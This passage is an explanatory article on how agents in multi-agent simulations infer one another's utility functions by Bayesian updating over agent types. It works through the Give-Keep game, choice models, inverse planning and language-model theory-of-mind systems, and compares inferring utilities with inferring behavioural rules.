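# Inferring other agents' utility functions in multi-agent simulations, and the role of priors over agent types

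## Agent types, utility functions and beliefs about them

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which several agents act in a shared environment, and what each one gains depends partly on what the others do. In many such simulations the agents' motives are private, so an agent has to infer what its partner wants from what the partner does. Game theorists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have arrived at much the same method for doing this. The agent starts with a list of possible partner types, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it watches the partner act.

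*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) uses a game between two players, Alice and Bob, as an illustration. They take turns, and on each turn a player can "give", which means losing 1 point so that the other gains 3, or "keep", which changes neither score. If both give once, each finishes 2 points ahead, but if Bob gives and Alice keeps, he loses 1 point and she gains 3. Bob moves first and has never met Alice. Whether helping her is a good idea depends on what she values, which he cannot see.

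### Three utility functions

The points in the game are payoffs. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent values them, and it may take in other players' payoffs as well as the agent's own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues work mainly with three. Writing U for utility and R for payoff, they are, for two players:

- Selfish: U = R(own)
- Altruistic: U = R(own) + R(other)
- Bayesian Reciprocator: U = R(own) + B × R(other)

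B, a number between 0 and 1, is the agent's current belief that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. With more players, the agent adds a term for each other player, and the Reciprocator keeps a separate belief about each.

The three formulas differ only in the welfare weight, λ, which multiplies the other player's payoff. In the Give-Keep game, λ determines whether the agent gives or keeps, because keeping scores 0 whatever the agent's utility function.

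| Utility function | Welfare weight λ | Utility of giving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | −1 | keep |
| Altruistic | 1 | −1 + 3 = 2 | give |
| Bayesian Reciprocator | B | 3B − 1 | give if B is above 1/3 |

A Bayesian Reciprocator therefore behaves like an Altruistic agent towards partners it trusts and like a Selfish one towards partners it no longer trusts. An Altruistic partner is not a Bayesian Reciprocator, so a Reciprocator that became certain it was facing one would stop giving, even though the partner would keep giving. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it cares about the welfare of its own kind. "Kind" refers only to how an agent values others, so two agents with different tastes in food or music can still be the same kind.

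### Types, priors and Bayes' rule

An agent type is a hypothesis about another agent, such as "Alice is Selfish" or "Alice is a Bayesian Reciprocator". The prior is the probability the inferring agent assigns to each type before it has seen its partner act. The model set is the set of types with a prior probability above zero.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give their Reciprocator a prior of 0.5 that any stranger is also a Reciprocator, and split the rest equally among the other types in the simulation. With the three types above, Selfish and Altruistic each get 0.25. If Bob is a Reciprocator, he scores giving at 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is higher than the 0 for not giving, so he starts by helping Alice.

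An agent's prior need not match the true population, which is the set of types the other agents actually have, with their frequencies. One of the simulations in the same work has four Reciprocators, three Selfish players and three Altruistic players. Each Reciprocator starts with a prior of 0.5 that another player is also a Reciprocator, but only a third of the other nine players are. The researchers deliberately chose the higher figure to encourage cooperative first moves.

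After Alice acts, Bob uses the likelihood to judge how strongly her action supports each type. The likelihood is the probability that an agent of that type would take the action he observed. Calculating it requires a choice model as well as a utility function, because a utility function ranks actions but does not specify how reliably the agent picks the best one. The choice model is an assumption about how a utility function translates into action probabilities, including the probability of mistakes. In these simulations, an agent picks the action with the highest utility, except that with a small probability a random action replaces the intended one. Bob therefore has to allow for a Selfish Alice occasionally giving by accident.

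The posterior is the set of probabilities Bob holds once he has taken her action into account. Bayes' rule says how to get there. Multiply each type's old probability by the probability that type gave to what just happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols:

P(type | action) = P(action | type) × P(type) ÷ Σ [P(action | t) × P(t)]

The left-hand side is the posterior. On the right, P(action | type) is the likelihood, P(type) is the prior, and the sum Σ runs over every type t in the model set. When Alice acts again, the current posterior becomes the new prior and the calculation repeats. Processing the whole history at once gives the same result. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) uses this approach in its standard version, where the likelihood of a history is the product of the probabilities that the type assigned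 to each action in it.

A type with a prior probability of zero also has a posterior of zero, because the formula multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The formula then divides by a total over the model set, so the posteriors add up to 1 even if the set doesn't include the agent's true type. Evidence can therefore only shift probability among the types in the set.

### A utility function or a complete behavioural rule

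So far every type has been a utility function, but a type can also be a complete behavioural rule, which specifies what the agent will do without explaining why. Albrecht and colleagues treat a type as a "blackbox" program that takes in the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each available action. The program can contain anything, including a utility function, a learning procedure or a handful of if-then statements.

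The best-known example is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose to cooperate or defect, and each gets a higher payoff that round by defecting, whatever the other does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. After the first round, four probabilities of cooperating describe it fully: 1 if both players cooperated in the previous round, 0 if only tit-for-tat did, 1 if only the other player did, and 0 if neither did. Bob can read the likelihood of any action directly from such a rule, without assuming a utility function or a separate choice model.

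A player who follows tit-for-tat cannot take the rule into a different game. Kleiman-Weiner's thesis summary, *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, gives the example of a player who may pay 1 to give 3 to A, pay 2 to give 7 to B, or do nothing. Tit-for-tat doesn't determine a choice here, since neither gift is labelled "cooperate" and there are two possible recipients. The utility functions still apply unchanged. A Selfish agent does nothing. An Altruistic agent scores the gifts at 2 and 5 and gives to B. A Reciprocator compares 3 times its belief about A, less 1, with 7 times its belief about B, less 2, and gives to neither if both are below zero. Evidence about what a player values in one game therefore helps predict what they will do in the next, provided that their values don't change.

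That portability depends on people or programs behaving as if they maximised something, and there is a reasonable case that they often don't. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, so one can predict that someone will step into a crosswalk without knowing where they are going or what they believe. Their system has a language model write short programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, then applies Bayes' rule to the programs. The calculation is the same as Bob's, but the types are now programs instead of utility functions. A model set can include both. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues enter the Bayesian Reciprocator in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, it holds beliefs over both utility functions and rules such as tit-for-tat.

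### From Harsanyi to theory of mind

The word "type" comes from game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, studied games whose players do not know one another's payoff functions. The running example is two firms competing on price, each unsure of the other's costs and finances. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, on what it thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of these games up to then.

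Harsanyi avoided the endless regress of beliefs about beliefs by replacing the game with an equivalent one, in which a lottery assigns every player a type before play begins. Each player learns only its own type, but everyone knows the odds. Harsanyi also describes the players as drawn at random from populations that contain a mixture of types. One probability distribution then replaces the regress, and the ordinary methods of game theory apply. A type is a list of attributes that determines both a player's payoff function and its beliefs about everyone else.

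The scheme requires everyone to know the odds of the lottery, which means that every player's prior has to match the true population. Albrecht and colleagues report, from a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that this requirement was what people objected to at the time. Harsanyi knew the assumption could fail. The last instalment, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, separates "consistent" games, in which the players' beliefs could all derive from one such lottery, from "inconsistent" games, in which they could not. Most agents in simulations now work without the assumption. The agent that Albrecht and colleagues study knows neither which types the others have nor how often each type occurs, so it has to rely on its own hypotheses.

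Cognitive scientists arrived at the same formula by studying how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set out an early version in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) and tested a fuller one in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). They proposed that an observer infers an agent's goals from its actions by inverting the process of planning. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze containing three marked goals, and at various pauses rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with those of several Bayesian models. In every model the agent tended to take the shortest route but sometimes strayed, and the models differed in their priors over goals. A model with one fixed goal correlated with people's ratings at 0.82, and one in which the goal could occasionally change correlated at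 0.97. In a second experiment, people saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been partway along, and the correlations were 0.57 and 0.95 respectively.

The same inference rule matched human judgement poorly or excellently depending on which hypotheses the prior included. The evidence that people do the full calculation is weaker than the 0.97 correlation makes it appear, because a crude shortcut that used only the dot's latest move scored 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second. In the first experiment, the shortcut did worse mainly on a small group of trials in which the latest moves were ambiguous. The correlations also measure only agreement with people, not whether the people or the model would be right about a real agent's goals.

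An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goals. Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict an agent's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) added beliefs to the model, representing them as probabilities and desires as a utility function. In one of the paper's scenes, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The model infers that the student prefers Korean to Lebanese food but most likely wanted a third truck, which sells Mexican food and is not in the scene. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to infer what the agent perceives, jointly with its beliefs and desires.

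The observer in that early work only watches and has no stake in the outcome. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues make the observer a player whose conclusions determine whom it helps, and in their evolutionary simulations the resulting agent outcompetes simpler ones under a wide range of conditions. Engineers had meanwhile adopted the method for "ad hoc teamwork", the problem of building an agent that can work with teammates it has never met, without prior coordination. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes Bayesian updating over a fixed list of teammate types as the traditional approach, and neural networks that learn their own representation of a teammate as the more recent one. Some recent systems still use predefined lists, though. *ReCollab* (2025) has a language model sort teammates into a finite set of behavioural types, and the agent in *Bayesian Partner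 Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) continually updates a posterior over which skill from a library its teammate is currently using.

### Where the prior comes from, and whether the truth is on the list

Bayes' rule specifies how an agent should revise its beliefs, but someone has to choose the agent's initial beliefs and the set of types it considers.

The prior can change an agent's first move, before it has any evidence about its partner. If Bob's prior that Alice is a Reciprocator were 0.3 instead of 0.5, giving would score −0.1 and he would start by keeping. If two Reciprocators with that prior met, the first to move would keep rather than give to the other. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set their prior by hand, report that their results hold up when they vary it, and leave learning it to later work. The designer of any simulation of this kind has to decide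 whether the prior should come from their own judgement, a calculation or the agents' experience with earlier partners.

The agent's set of candidate types may also leave out its partner's real type. Albrecht and colleagues list three sources for the types: experts who know the problem, automatic generation from a task description, and machine learning on records of past behaviour. None of these guarantees that the real type is included. It always is in the tournaments of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, because the prior covers every type that takes part. Suppose instead that Alice wants to keep the two players' running totals equal, so she gives when she is ahead and keeps when she is behind, but Bob's list holds only Selfish, Altruistic and Bayesian Reciprocator. Bob will fit her to one of these types or waver between them. His probabilities will add up to 1 however long he watches, so their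 total will not show him that her type is missing.

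## How one observed action changes a belief about a utility function

If Bob's list of possible types includes Alice's, a single action by her can determine whether he keeps helping her. For each type, he works out what Alice would choose and uses a choice model to turn that into action probabilities. He then multiplies the probability of the action he saw by his prior for that type, and rescales the results to sum to one. These steps are mostly arithmetic, but he has to assume the choice model, and two reasonable models can lead him to opposite decisions after the same action.

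### The Give-Keep game, worked through

This time Alice moves first, so her action cannot be a reply to anything Bob has done. She can either pay 1 to give him 3 or keep the 1. Bob again starts with the prior that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use, which assigns probability 1/2 to the Reciprocator and 1/4 to each of the other two types.

A Selfish Alice would keep and an Altruistic Alice would give. A Reciprocator's choice depends on her belief about Bob. She has not seen him act, so her belief is also at 0.5, and she scores giving at 0.5 and gives.

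Now suppose that agents take the action they intend with probability 0.95 and slip into the other one with probability 0.05.

| Type | Prior | Intended action | P(give) | Prior × P(give) | Posterior after "give" | Posterior after "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Reciprocator | 0.50 | give | 0.95 | 0.4750 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Altruistic | 0.25 | give | 0.95 | 0.2375 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Selfish | 0.25 | keep | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

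The products in the fifth column add up to 0.725, the probability Bob had assigned to Alice giving. Dividing each product by 0.725 yields the posterior after "give". For "keep", the likelihoods are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95, and the products add up to 0.275.

The paper gives slightly different likelihoods, with 1 − ε for the intended action and ε/|G| for each of the others, where ε is the error probability and |G| is the number of actions. These don't add up to 1. With two actions and ε = 0.05, they are 0.95 and 0.025, so one "keep" would be 38-to-1 evidence that Alice is Selfish instead of 19-to-1, and would raise Bob's belief that she is to 0.93 instead of 0.86. The paper describes an error as a random action other than the intended one, so the consistent value is ε/(|G| − 1), which gives the 0.05 in the table.

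Bob now decides whether to give or keep. Giving scores 3B − 1 for him, where B is his belief that Alice is a Reciprocator, so it beats keeping only if B is above 1/3. If Alice gave, B is 0.66, giving scores 0.97, and he gives. If she kept, B is 0.09, giving scores −0.73, and he keeps. For a gift that takes c from Bob and brings Alice b, the threshold is c/b, so he will sacrifice more as B rises. To bring Alice 3, he would sacrifice up to 1.50 at the prior and up to 1.97 after she has given once.

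Alice's gift doesn't help Bob tell whether she is a Reciprocator or an Altruist, because both types would have given. He still considers her twice as likely to be a Reciprocator as an Altruist. However often Alice gives in situations where both types would, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator cannot rise above 2/3. Similarly, in the simulations, a Reciprocator often recognises a Selfish partner within a few interactions but takes longer to tell an Altruistic partner from another Reciprocator.

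### How fast the belief moves

The speed of learning is easier to see in log-odds. The odds between two types are the ratio of their probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln [P(action | Reciprocator) ÷ P(action | Selfish)]

With likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.05, each "give" adds ln 19, or about 2.94 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), to the log-odds, and each "keep" subtracts the same amount. An Alice who always intends to give will keep by mistake one time in twenty, so on average an observation adds 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65 nats in favour of the true hypothesis.

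Errors reduce this figure in two ways, by making each action weaker evidence and by making misleading actions more common. If agents carry out their intention with probability 0.85, the average drops to about 1.2 nats, and at 0.7 it is 0.34. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 requires 4.6 nats, or about two observations at 0.95, four at 0.85 and fourteen at 0.7. At 0.5 the action carries no information. This is why the Reciprocators in the simulations need longer games to sustain cooperation when errors are more frequent.

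Those are averages, and a single early mistake can sharply lower Bob's belief that Alice is a Reciprocator. Suppose she is one, and she gives once and then keeps by accident. If a Reciprocator would have intended to give both times, the two actions cancel exactly, so Bob returns to his prior and is still willing to give. If the accident comes first, his belief drops to 0.09 and he stops helping at once. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the weight people put on first impressions. Their agent forgives an error more readily once it is confident about its partner.

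### When mistakes depend on what they cost

In the slip model a mistake is equally likely whether it costs the agent a little or a lot. The main alternative, softmax or the Boltzmann rule, makes expensive mistakes rarer:

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × U(a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′, so the probabilities add up to 1. The precision parameter β controls how closely behaviour follows utility. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and when β is large the agent almost always picks the best one. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes the rule as widely used in inverse planning and in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour.

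Here is Alice's first move again under three choice models, with the same prior and the same utilities.

| Choice model | P(give), Reciprocator | P(give), Altruistic | P(give), Selfish | Belief in Reciprocator after "give" | Belief in Reciprocator after "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% slips | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Softmax, β = 3 | 0.82 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

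After "keep", an observer who assumes 5% slips or softmax with β = 3 stops giving. One who assumes softmax with β = 1 has a belief of 0.47, well above the threshold of 1/3, and continues giving. A Reciprocator initially prefers giving by only 0.5 points, so at low precision she will often keep, and keeping is weak evidence of her type. Unlike the slip model, softmax also separates Reciprocators from Altruists on the first move. An Altruist prefers giving by 2 points and is more likely to do it, so at β = 1 a gift lowers the ratio of Reciprocators to Altruists from 2 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1.

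For a simulation whose programmer has built in 5% slips, the slip model is correct. For people or language models, nobody knows β in advance, so the observer has to assume a value or infer one by treating β as another unknown. Suppose Bob thinks β = 1 and β = 3 are equally likely. After Alice chooses "keep", his belief that she is a Reciprocator is 0.38, so he still gives. His probability that β = 1 rises to 0.55, which means he attributes part of her behaviour to carelessness.

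There is a catch, which is that doubling every utility and halving β leaves every action probability unchanged. No amount of behaviour can fix both the scale of the utilities and the precision. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, deal with this by requiring the sizes of the preference weights to add up to 1. They fit a choice rule that combines softmax with random lapses. In its simplest form it is:

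P(a) = (1 − ε) × softmax(a) + ε/|G|

Here a lapse can produce any action, including the best one, so dividing by |G| is correct this time. The full version adds a discount on future payoffs, a chance of looking only one round ahead, and a tendency to repeat the previous action.

Abels and colleagues applied the model to three open-weight language models playing games about shared resources against scripted partners. A low contribution might mean that the player cares little about others, discounts future benefits or fails to plan for them. The researchers therefore estimated preferences and decision errors together, and ran some scenarios ten times each to measure how much the choices varied. The joint model predicted held-out choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning or restricted the errors in other ways. This is good evidence that the extra parameters capture something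 regular in the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the model separates errors from preferences correctly, since different combinations of the two can predict similar choices.

### Many goals and long plans

In the Give-Keep game, the observer can work out what each type would do with a line of arithmetic. In a maze with locked doors, the value of a step depends on everything the agent could do afterwards, so the observer has to solve a planning problem for every candidate goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) makes this manageable by assuming that the observed agent can't solve the whole problem either.

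Their agent searches for a plan until it uses up a randomly drawn budget, carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Its mistakes come from short-sighted planning, whereas softmax puts them down to noise in each step. An observer who makes this assumption only has to extend each hypothetical plan as far as the agent has actually got. The algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), does so as follows:

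1. Draw a set of hypotheses, or "particles", from the prior. Each consists of a goal and, later, a partial plan for reaching it.
2. When a new observation arrives, extend any plan that does not reach that far.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability it gave to the observation, then rescale the weights. The total weight on a goal approximates its posterior probability.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, replace the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. Then try out changes: a different goal close to the agent's current position, or a new plan from the point where the old one parted from the observed path.

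The third step is Bob's calculation with particles instead of types. The fourth lets the algorithm restore a goal it has discarded, which matters when an agent changes direction.

In one of the test mazes, an agent walks away with one key, then turns back to fetch a second. Under a softmax model, reversing an earlier step is ordinary noise, so the observer still favours the gem that the first key suggested. Under SIPS, the return is part of a new plan, and the observer switches to the right gem. Across ten such paths, SIPS's inferences correlated at 0.89 with people's judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with softmax. Only eight people took part.

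In the largest problem, with 20 possible goals and about 10³⁰ states, SIPS ranked the true goal first 87% of the time after seeing three quarters of the path, and took 28 seconds per step. The standard baseline took 1,069 seconds per step and scored 5%, the same as guessing among 20 goals. Its planning calculation had failed to converge, so the comparison mainly shows that the older method was unusable at this size. A second baseline reached 100%, but it received the whole path in advance and so could not work in real time. In the maze, SIPS did better than this second baseline early on, ranking the right goal first 74% of the time after a quarter of the path, against 44%. The researchers generated the imperfect paths with the same planning model that SIPS assumes, which gave it some advantage.

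Zhi-Xuan (2025), in *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, reports that SIPS now runs faster than real time with hundreds of possible goals. When the list of hypotheses is short, sampling is unnecessary. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) runs SIPS with one particle for every combination of goal and belief, so the calculation covers the whole list. It also saves computing time by dropping any hypothesis whose probability falls below 0.1. In the Give-Keep game, this cut-off would make Bob rule out the Reciprocator, the correct type, after one accidental "keep", because that action lowers its probability to 0.09.

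### When nobody can write the list

All of this assumes that someone can write down the possible goals beforehand. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this assumption by generating possible goals from observations. In its example, an agent is spelling a word with lettered blocks. When the paper's system sees "i" on top of "n", it proposes "pink" as a possible word, then uses Bayesian filtering to test that proposal against later moves.

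Language models can do the same for situations described in ordinary words. The best-documented system is *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. The language model reads a story, proposes a few values for each hidden variable, such as a goal or a belief, and estimates each conditional probability, such as how likely someone with a given belief and goal is to take the observed action. The system then combines these estimates into a posterior using ordinary arithmetic. If the answer is still uncertain, it adds a variable or includes an earlier moment of the story, and tries again.

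In one test story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor is busy elsewhere, and Noor makes the drink. The system must infer which milk Noor thinks is in the pitcher. Its first, minimal model assigned a probability of 0.5 to each. Its enlarged model assigned 0.9 to oat milk, the correct answer.

Across five benchmarks of questions like this, AutoToM averaged 82.4%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and about 74% for the best reasoning model tested. On Baker and colleagues' food-truck scenes, AutoToM's probability estimates of what the agent wanted had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgements, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o's. In a simulated household, a helper that used AutoToM to infer its partner's goal sped up the task by 27.7%, compared with 6.8% for one using GPT-4o and 6.3% for one that picked goals at random.

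The arithmetic is exact, so any error must come from the hypotheses or the estimated probabilities. The rule for enlarging the model is one weak point, because it favors confident answers that take little computation, and a confident answer can be wrong. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the system sometimes fails to identify a relevant variable. Another difficulty is deciding which facts belong in which estimate. The swap of the milk changes what is in the pitcher, but it must not affect the estimate of Noor's belief, because Noor did not see the swap. *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that systems of this kind usually leave such decisions implicit.

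The likelihood of an action also depends on what else the person could have done. The Give-Keep game has only two possible actions, but in everyday life the alternatives aren't listed and someone has to supply them. An observer who sees two people share one burrito may conclude that they are close, but less so if the food truck had only one left. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate the alternatives and score each for how well it meets the goal, how much effort it takes and how much physical or emotional exposure it involves. The scores then go into an inverse-planning model, which weighs reward against physical effort, as standard models do, and also against the discomfort of exposure, which closeness lowers. The model can therefore explain the shared burrito by strong hunger, by the effort of finding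 a knife or by a close relationship, and evidence for one explanation weakens the others. In six experiments with 1,554 people, it captured how participants weighed these explanations.

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot has to work out what a person is trying to build. A language model predicts the person's actions under each candidate goal, then assesses how well the predictions fit what the person did. This assessment replaces the likelihood, P(action | type), in Bayes' rule.

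### Training a model to skip the calculation

All these estimates take time, which is a problem for a helper that has to act at every step. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, whose team overlaps with AutoToM's, trained small language models to output several hypotheses and their probabilities in one pass. Nobody has to label the training data with people's real goals. The training reward is:

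Σ q × ln(likelihood × prior) − Σ q × ln q

Here q is the probability the model reports for a hypothesis. The first sum is higher when the model puts more probability on hypotheses that are plausible and explain the observed actions. The second is the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely. If the model's report covers every hypothesis on the list, the reward is highest when q equals the Bayesian posterior. In the Give-Keep game after "give", the reward is ln 0.725, or −0.32, for reporting the correct 0.66, 0.33 and 0.02, compared with ln 0.475, or −0.74, for putting all the probability on the Reciprocator.

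Zhang, Lu and colleagues also re-tested AutoToM with newer language models. It still helped on two-option questions about a simulated household, raising GPT-5.2's score from 65.0% to 76.5% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 67.2% to 80.2%. But GPT-5.2 reached 73.5% without AutoToM when allowed to reason at length, which cut AutoToM's advantage from 11.5 points to 3. On questions about a grid world, AutoToM raised GPT-5.2's score from 50.7% to 57.3% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 68.0% to 47.0%. The grid-world comparison isn't quite fair, because AutoToM had to work from a written transcript while the unaided models saw the picture.

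MindZero's small models scored between 73% and 78% on the household questions and above 92% on the grid world. When both methods used the same 4-billion-parameter model, MindZero needed about a fourteenth of AutoToM's computation per household question. However, MindZero was trained on the same kinds of task as the tests, while AutoToM needs no training for a new domain. When 12 people did chores in the simulated household, a MindZero helper made them 19.7% faster and a Gemini 3 Flash helper made them 23.4% faster. The difference between the two helpers was not statistically significant.

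Tracking several hypotheses accounted for much of the benefit. With simulated partners, the helper's speedup was 19.1%, but it fell to 10.3% when the model could output only its best guess. Without the entropy term, the model converged on one goal too early, and the speedup fell to 5.2%. Removing the prior reduced the speedup only to 17.0%, but it exposed a loophole in the reward. Almost any action looks likely under a goal that includes every object in the house, and only a prior that gives such goals low probability rules them out.

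## Inferring utility functions compared with inferring behavioural rules

If Bob plays the same game with Alice every day, he may only need to know that she copies his last move, not what she values. Her utility function becomes more useful when the payoffs keep changing, because it still applies in a new game.

Simulations support inferring Alice's utility function rather than her behavioural rule, but only when Bob keeps meeting her for long enough to learn about her and what he learns affects his own best move. When the game stays the same, or when Alice acts out of habit, inferring her rule can work as well or better.

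### Tournaments with changing payoffs

Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, tested the two approaches in the same tournaments. In each round, two players choose A or B at the same time, with payoffs that change between rounds. The players can see the payoffs but not each other's welfare weight λ.

Seven agents took part. One played tit-for-tat, copying the letter its opponent had chosen in the previous round. Three had fixed welfare weights of 0 (selfish), 1 (altruistic) and −1 (spiteful). These three did not model the opponent and assumed it was equally likely to choose either letter. The last three had the same welfare weights but inferred the opponent's λ.

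An inferring agent started with a uniform prior on λ from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.02, and assumed softmax choices with a precision of 10. In each round it drew one value of λ from its posterior, calculated the probability that an opponent with that λ would choose A, and picked its own action in response. It then updated the posterior based on the opponent's action.

A made-up game shows how this can help.

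| | Alice plays A | Alice plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Bob plays A | Bob 4, Alice 3 | Bob 0, Alice 2 |
| Bob plays B | Bob 0, Alice 3 | Bob 8, Alice 2 |

Suppose Alice expects Bob to choose at random. She scores A at 3 + 2λ and B at 2 + 4λ, so she plays B only if her λ is above 1/2. A selfish Bob with no model of Alice expects an average of 2 from A and 4 from B, so he plays B, and if Alice is selfish he gets nothing. If he has learned from earlier games that her λ is near 0, he plays A and gets 4. If he has learned that it is near 1, he plays B and gets 8. If he followed tit-for-tat, he would copy the letter Alice last played, which is irrelevant to this game.

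Every pair of agents, including pairs of the same type, played 100 rounds. Qi and Vul repeated the tournament 20 times for each of three classes of game. They then ran an evolutionary simulation in which all seven types began with equal shares of the population, and types with higher average payoffs against the current mix of types grew faster.

| Class of game | Average payoffs across opponents | Result of the evolutionary run |
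|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs | Tit-for-tat and both selfish agents are about equal | Tit-for-tat dominates |
| Symmetric games, where the two players' positions are interchangeable | Both selfish agents beat tit-for-tat | About 70% selfish without inference, 30% selfish with inference |
| All 2×2 games | The inferring selfish agent generally does best, and tit-for-tat does no better than random choice | The inferring selfish agent dominates |

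In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player who looks only at the current round gains nothing by predicting the opponent, because defecting always gives a higher payoff. The selfish agents do well while there are altruists to exploit, but the altruists die out quickly and tit-for-tat takes over.

In symmetric games, inference helped the selfish agent against the three non-inferring agents but hurt it against tit-for-tat and against the selfish and altruistic agents that were also inferring. The inferring agent treats every opponent as a non-inferring agent with a fixed λ, so it mispredicted tit-for-tat and the other inferring agents. Also, when two selfish inferring agents play a symmetric game and either concludes that the other's λ is 0, neither can score more than a non-inferring selfish agent would in its place. This limit does not hold when payoffs can be asymmetric, and the inferring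 agent won in that setting even though its model of the other inferring agents was still wrong.

Qi and Vul also checked what the selfish inferring agent believed after 100 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemmas, it estimated λ accurately for the non-inferring selfish and altruistic agents, but not for the spiteful one, because every agent with a negative λ defects. Because tit-for-tat had copied its defections, the inferring agent concluded that tit-for-tat was selfish. An observer who cooperated would have seen tit-for-tat cooperate and would probably have judged it much kinder. So when a partner follows a rule, an inferred λ can still predict its behaviour as long as the observer behaves as before. If the observer changes its behaviour, it needs to know the rule to predict how the partner will respond.

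### A better rule, and payoffs the observer misjudges

These tournaments are a harsh test of tit-for-tat, because it copies the letter labelling the opponent's last action, and that is close to choosing at random when the letters have no fixed meaning. A stronger competitor would judge how kind the opponent's action was in the game at hand and reciprocate that kindness or unkindness. The evolutionary runs are also limited because they started from only one mix of agents.

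Qi, Wang and Powell (2023), in *The evolution of reciprocity based on welfare tradeoff ratios*, studied such a competitor, a heuristic similar to tit-for-tat. They report that when both players have perfect information about the payoffs, this heuristic is unbeatable and inferring the opponent's welfare weight brings no benefit. The heuristic has problems when the player who acts knows the payoffs more accurately than the player who observes. Suppose Alice refuses to give Bob a gift that would have cost her 4, but Bob thinks it would have cost her only 1. If Bob follows the heuristic, which reacts to her last action, he treats her refusal as unkind and responds unkindly. If he instead estimates λ from many games, he can treat the refusal as one uncertain piece of evidence among others. In the simulations, reciprocity based on inferred welfare weights was robust to such misperceptions.

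Qi, in *Understanding the representation and dynamics of welfare tradeoff ratios*, identifies stable opponents and variable payoffs as the two requirements for this kind of inference to evolve. In behavioural experiments, people did infer welfare weights under these conditions. In games where the players depend less on each other, a reciprocal agent that inferred welfare weights performed best with or without noise. However, it had a unique advantage only when there was noise and it was also unsure what payoffs its opponent perceived. Variable payoffs alone therefore don't give inference an advantage over a well-designed rule.

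### A set of games that keeps growing

Economists reached a similar conclusion with a counting argument. In *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (2014), Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson consider players who take turns moving through a fixed game tree. In each round, the outcomes at the ends of the tree are drawn at random from a pool, which occasionally gains a new outcome. Players know what each outcome is worth to themselves but not to anyone else, and they can see the whole history of play.

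One kind of player learns each game separately and follows a fixed rule, such as picking at random, whenever a game is new. The other kind learns its opponents' preferences. The last player to move takes the outcome it likes better, so its choice reveals a preference between two outcomes. Once earlier players know the last player's preferences, they can interpret the choices of the second-to-last player, and so on back through the game tree.

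There are far more possible games than pairs of outcomes. With N outcomes and T ends to the tree, the number of pairs grows like N² and the number of games like Nᵀ. Kimbrough and colleagues let the pool reach size N after about N^α rounds, so that a larger α means slower novelty. Here are the numbers for a tree with four ends and α = 3:

| Outcomes in the pool | Rounds played by then | Pairs of different outcomes | Possible games |
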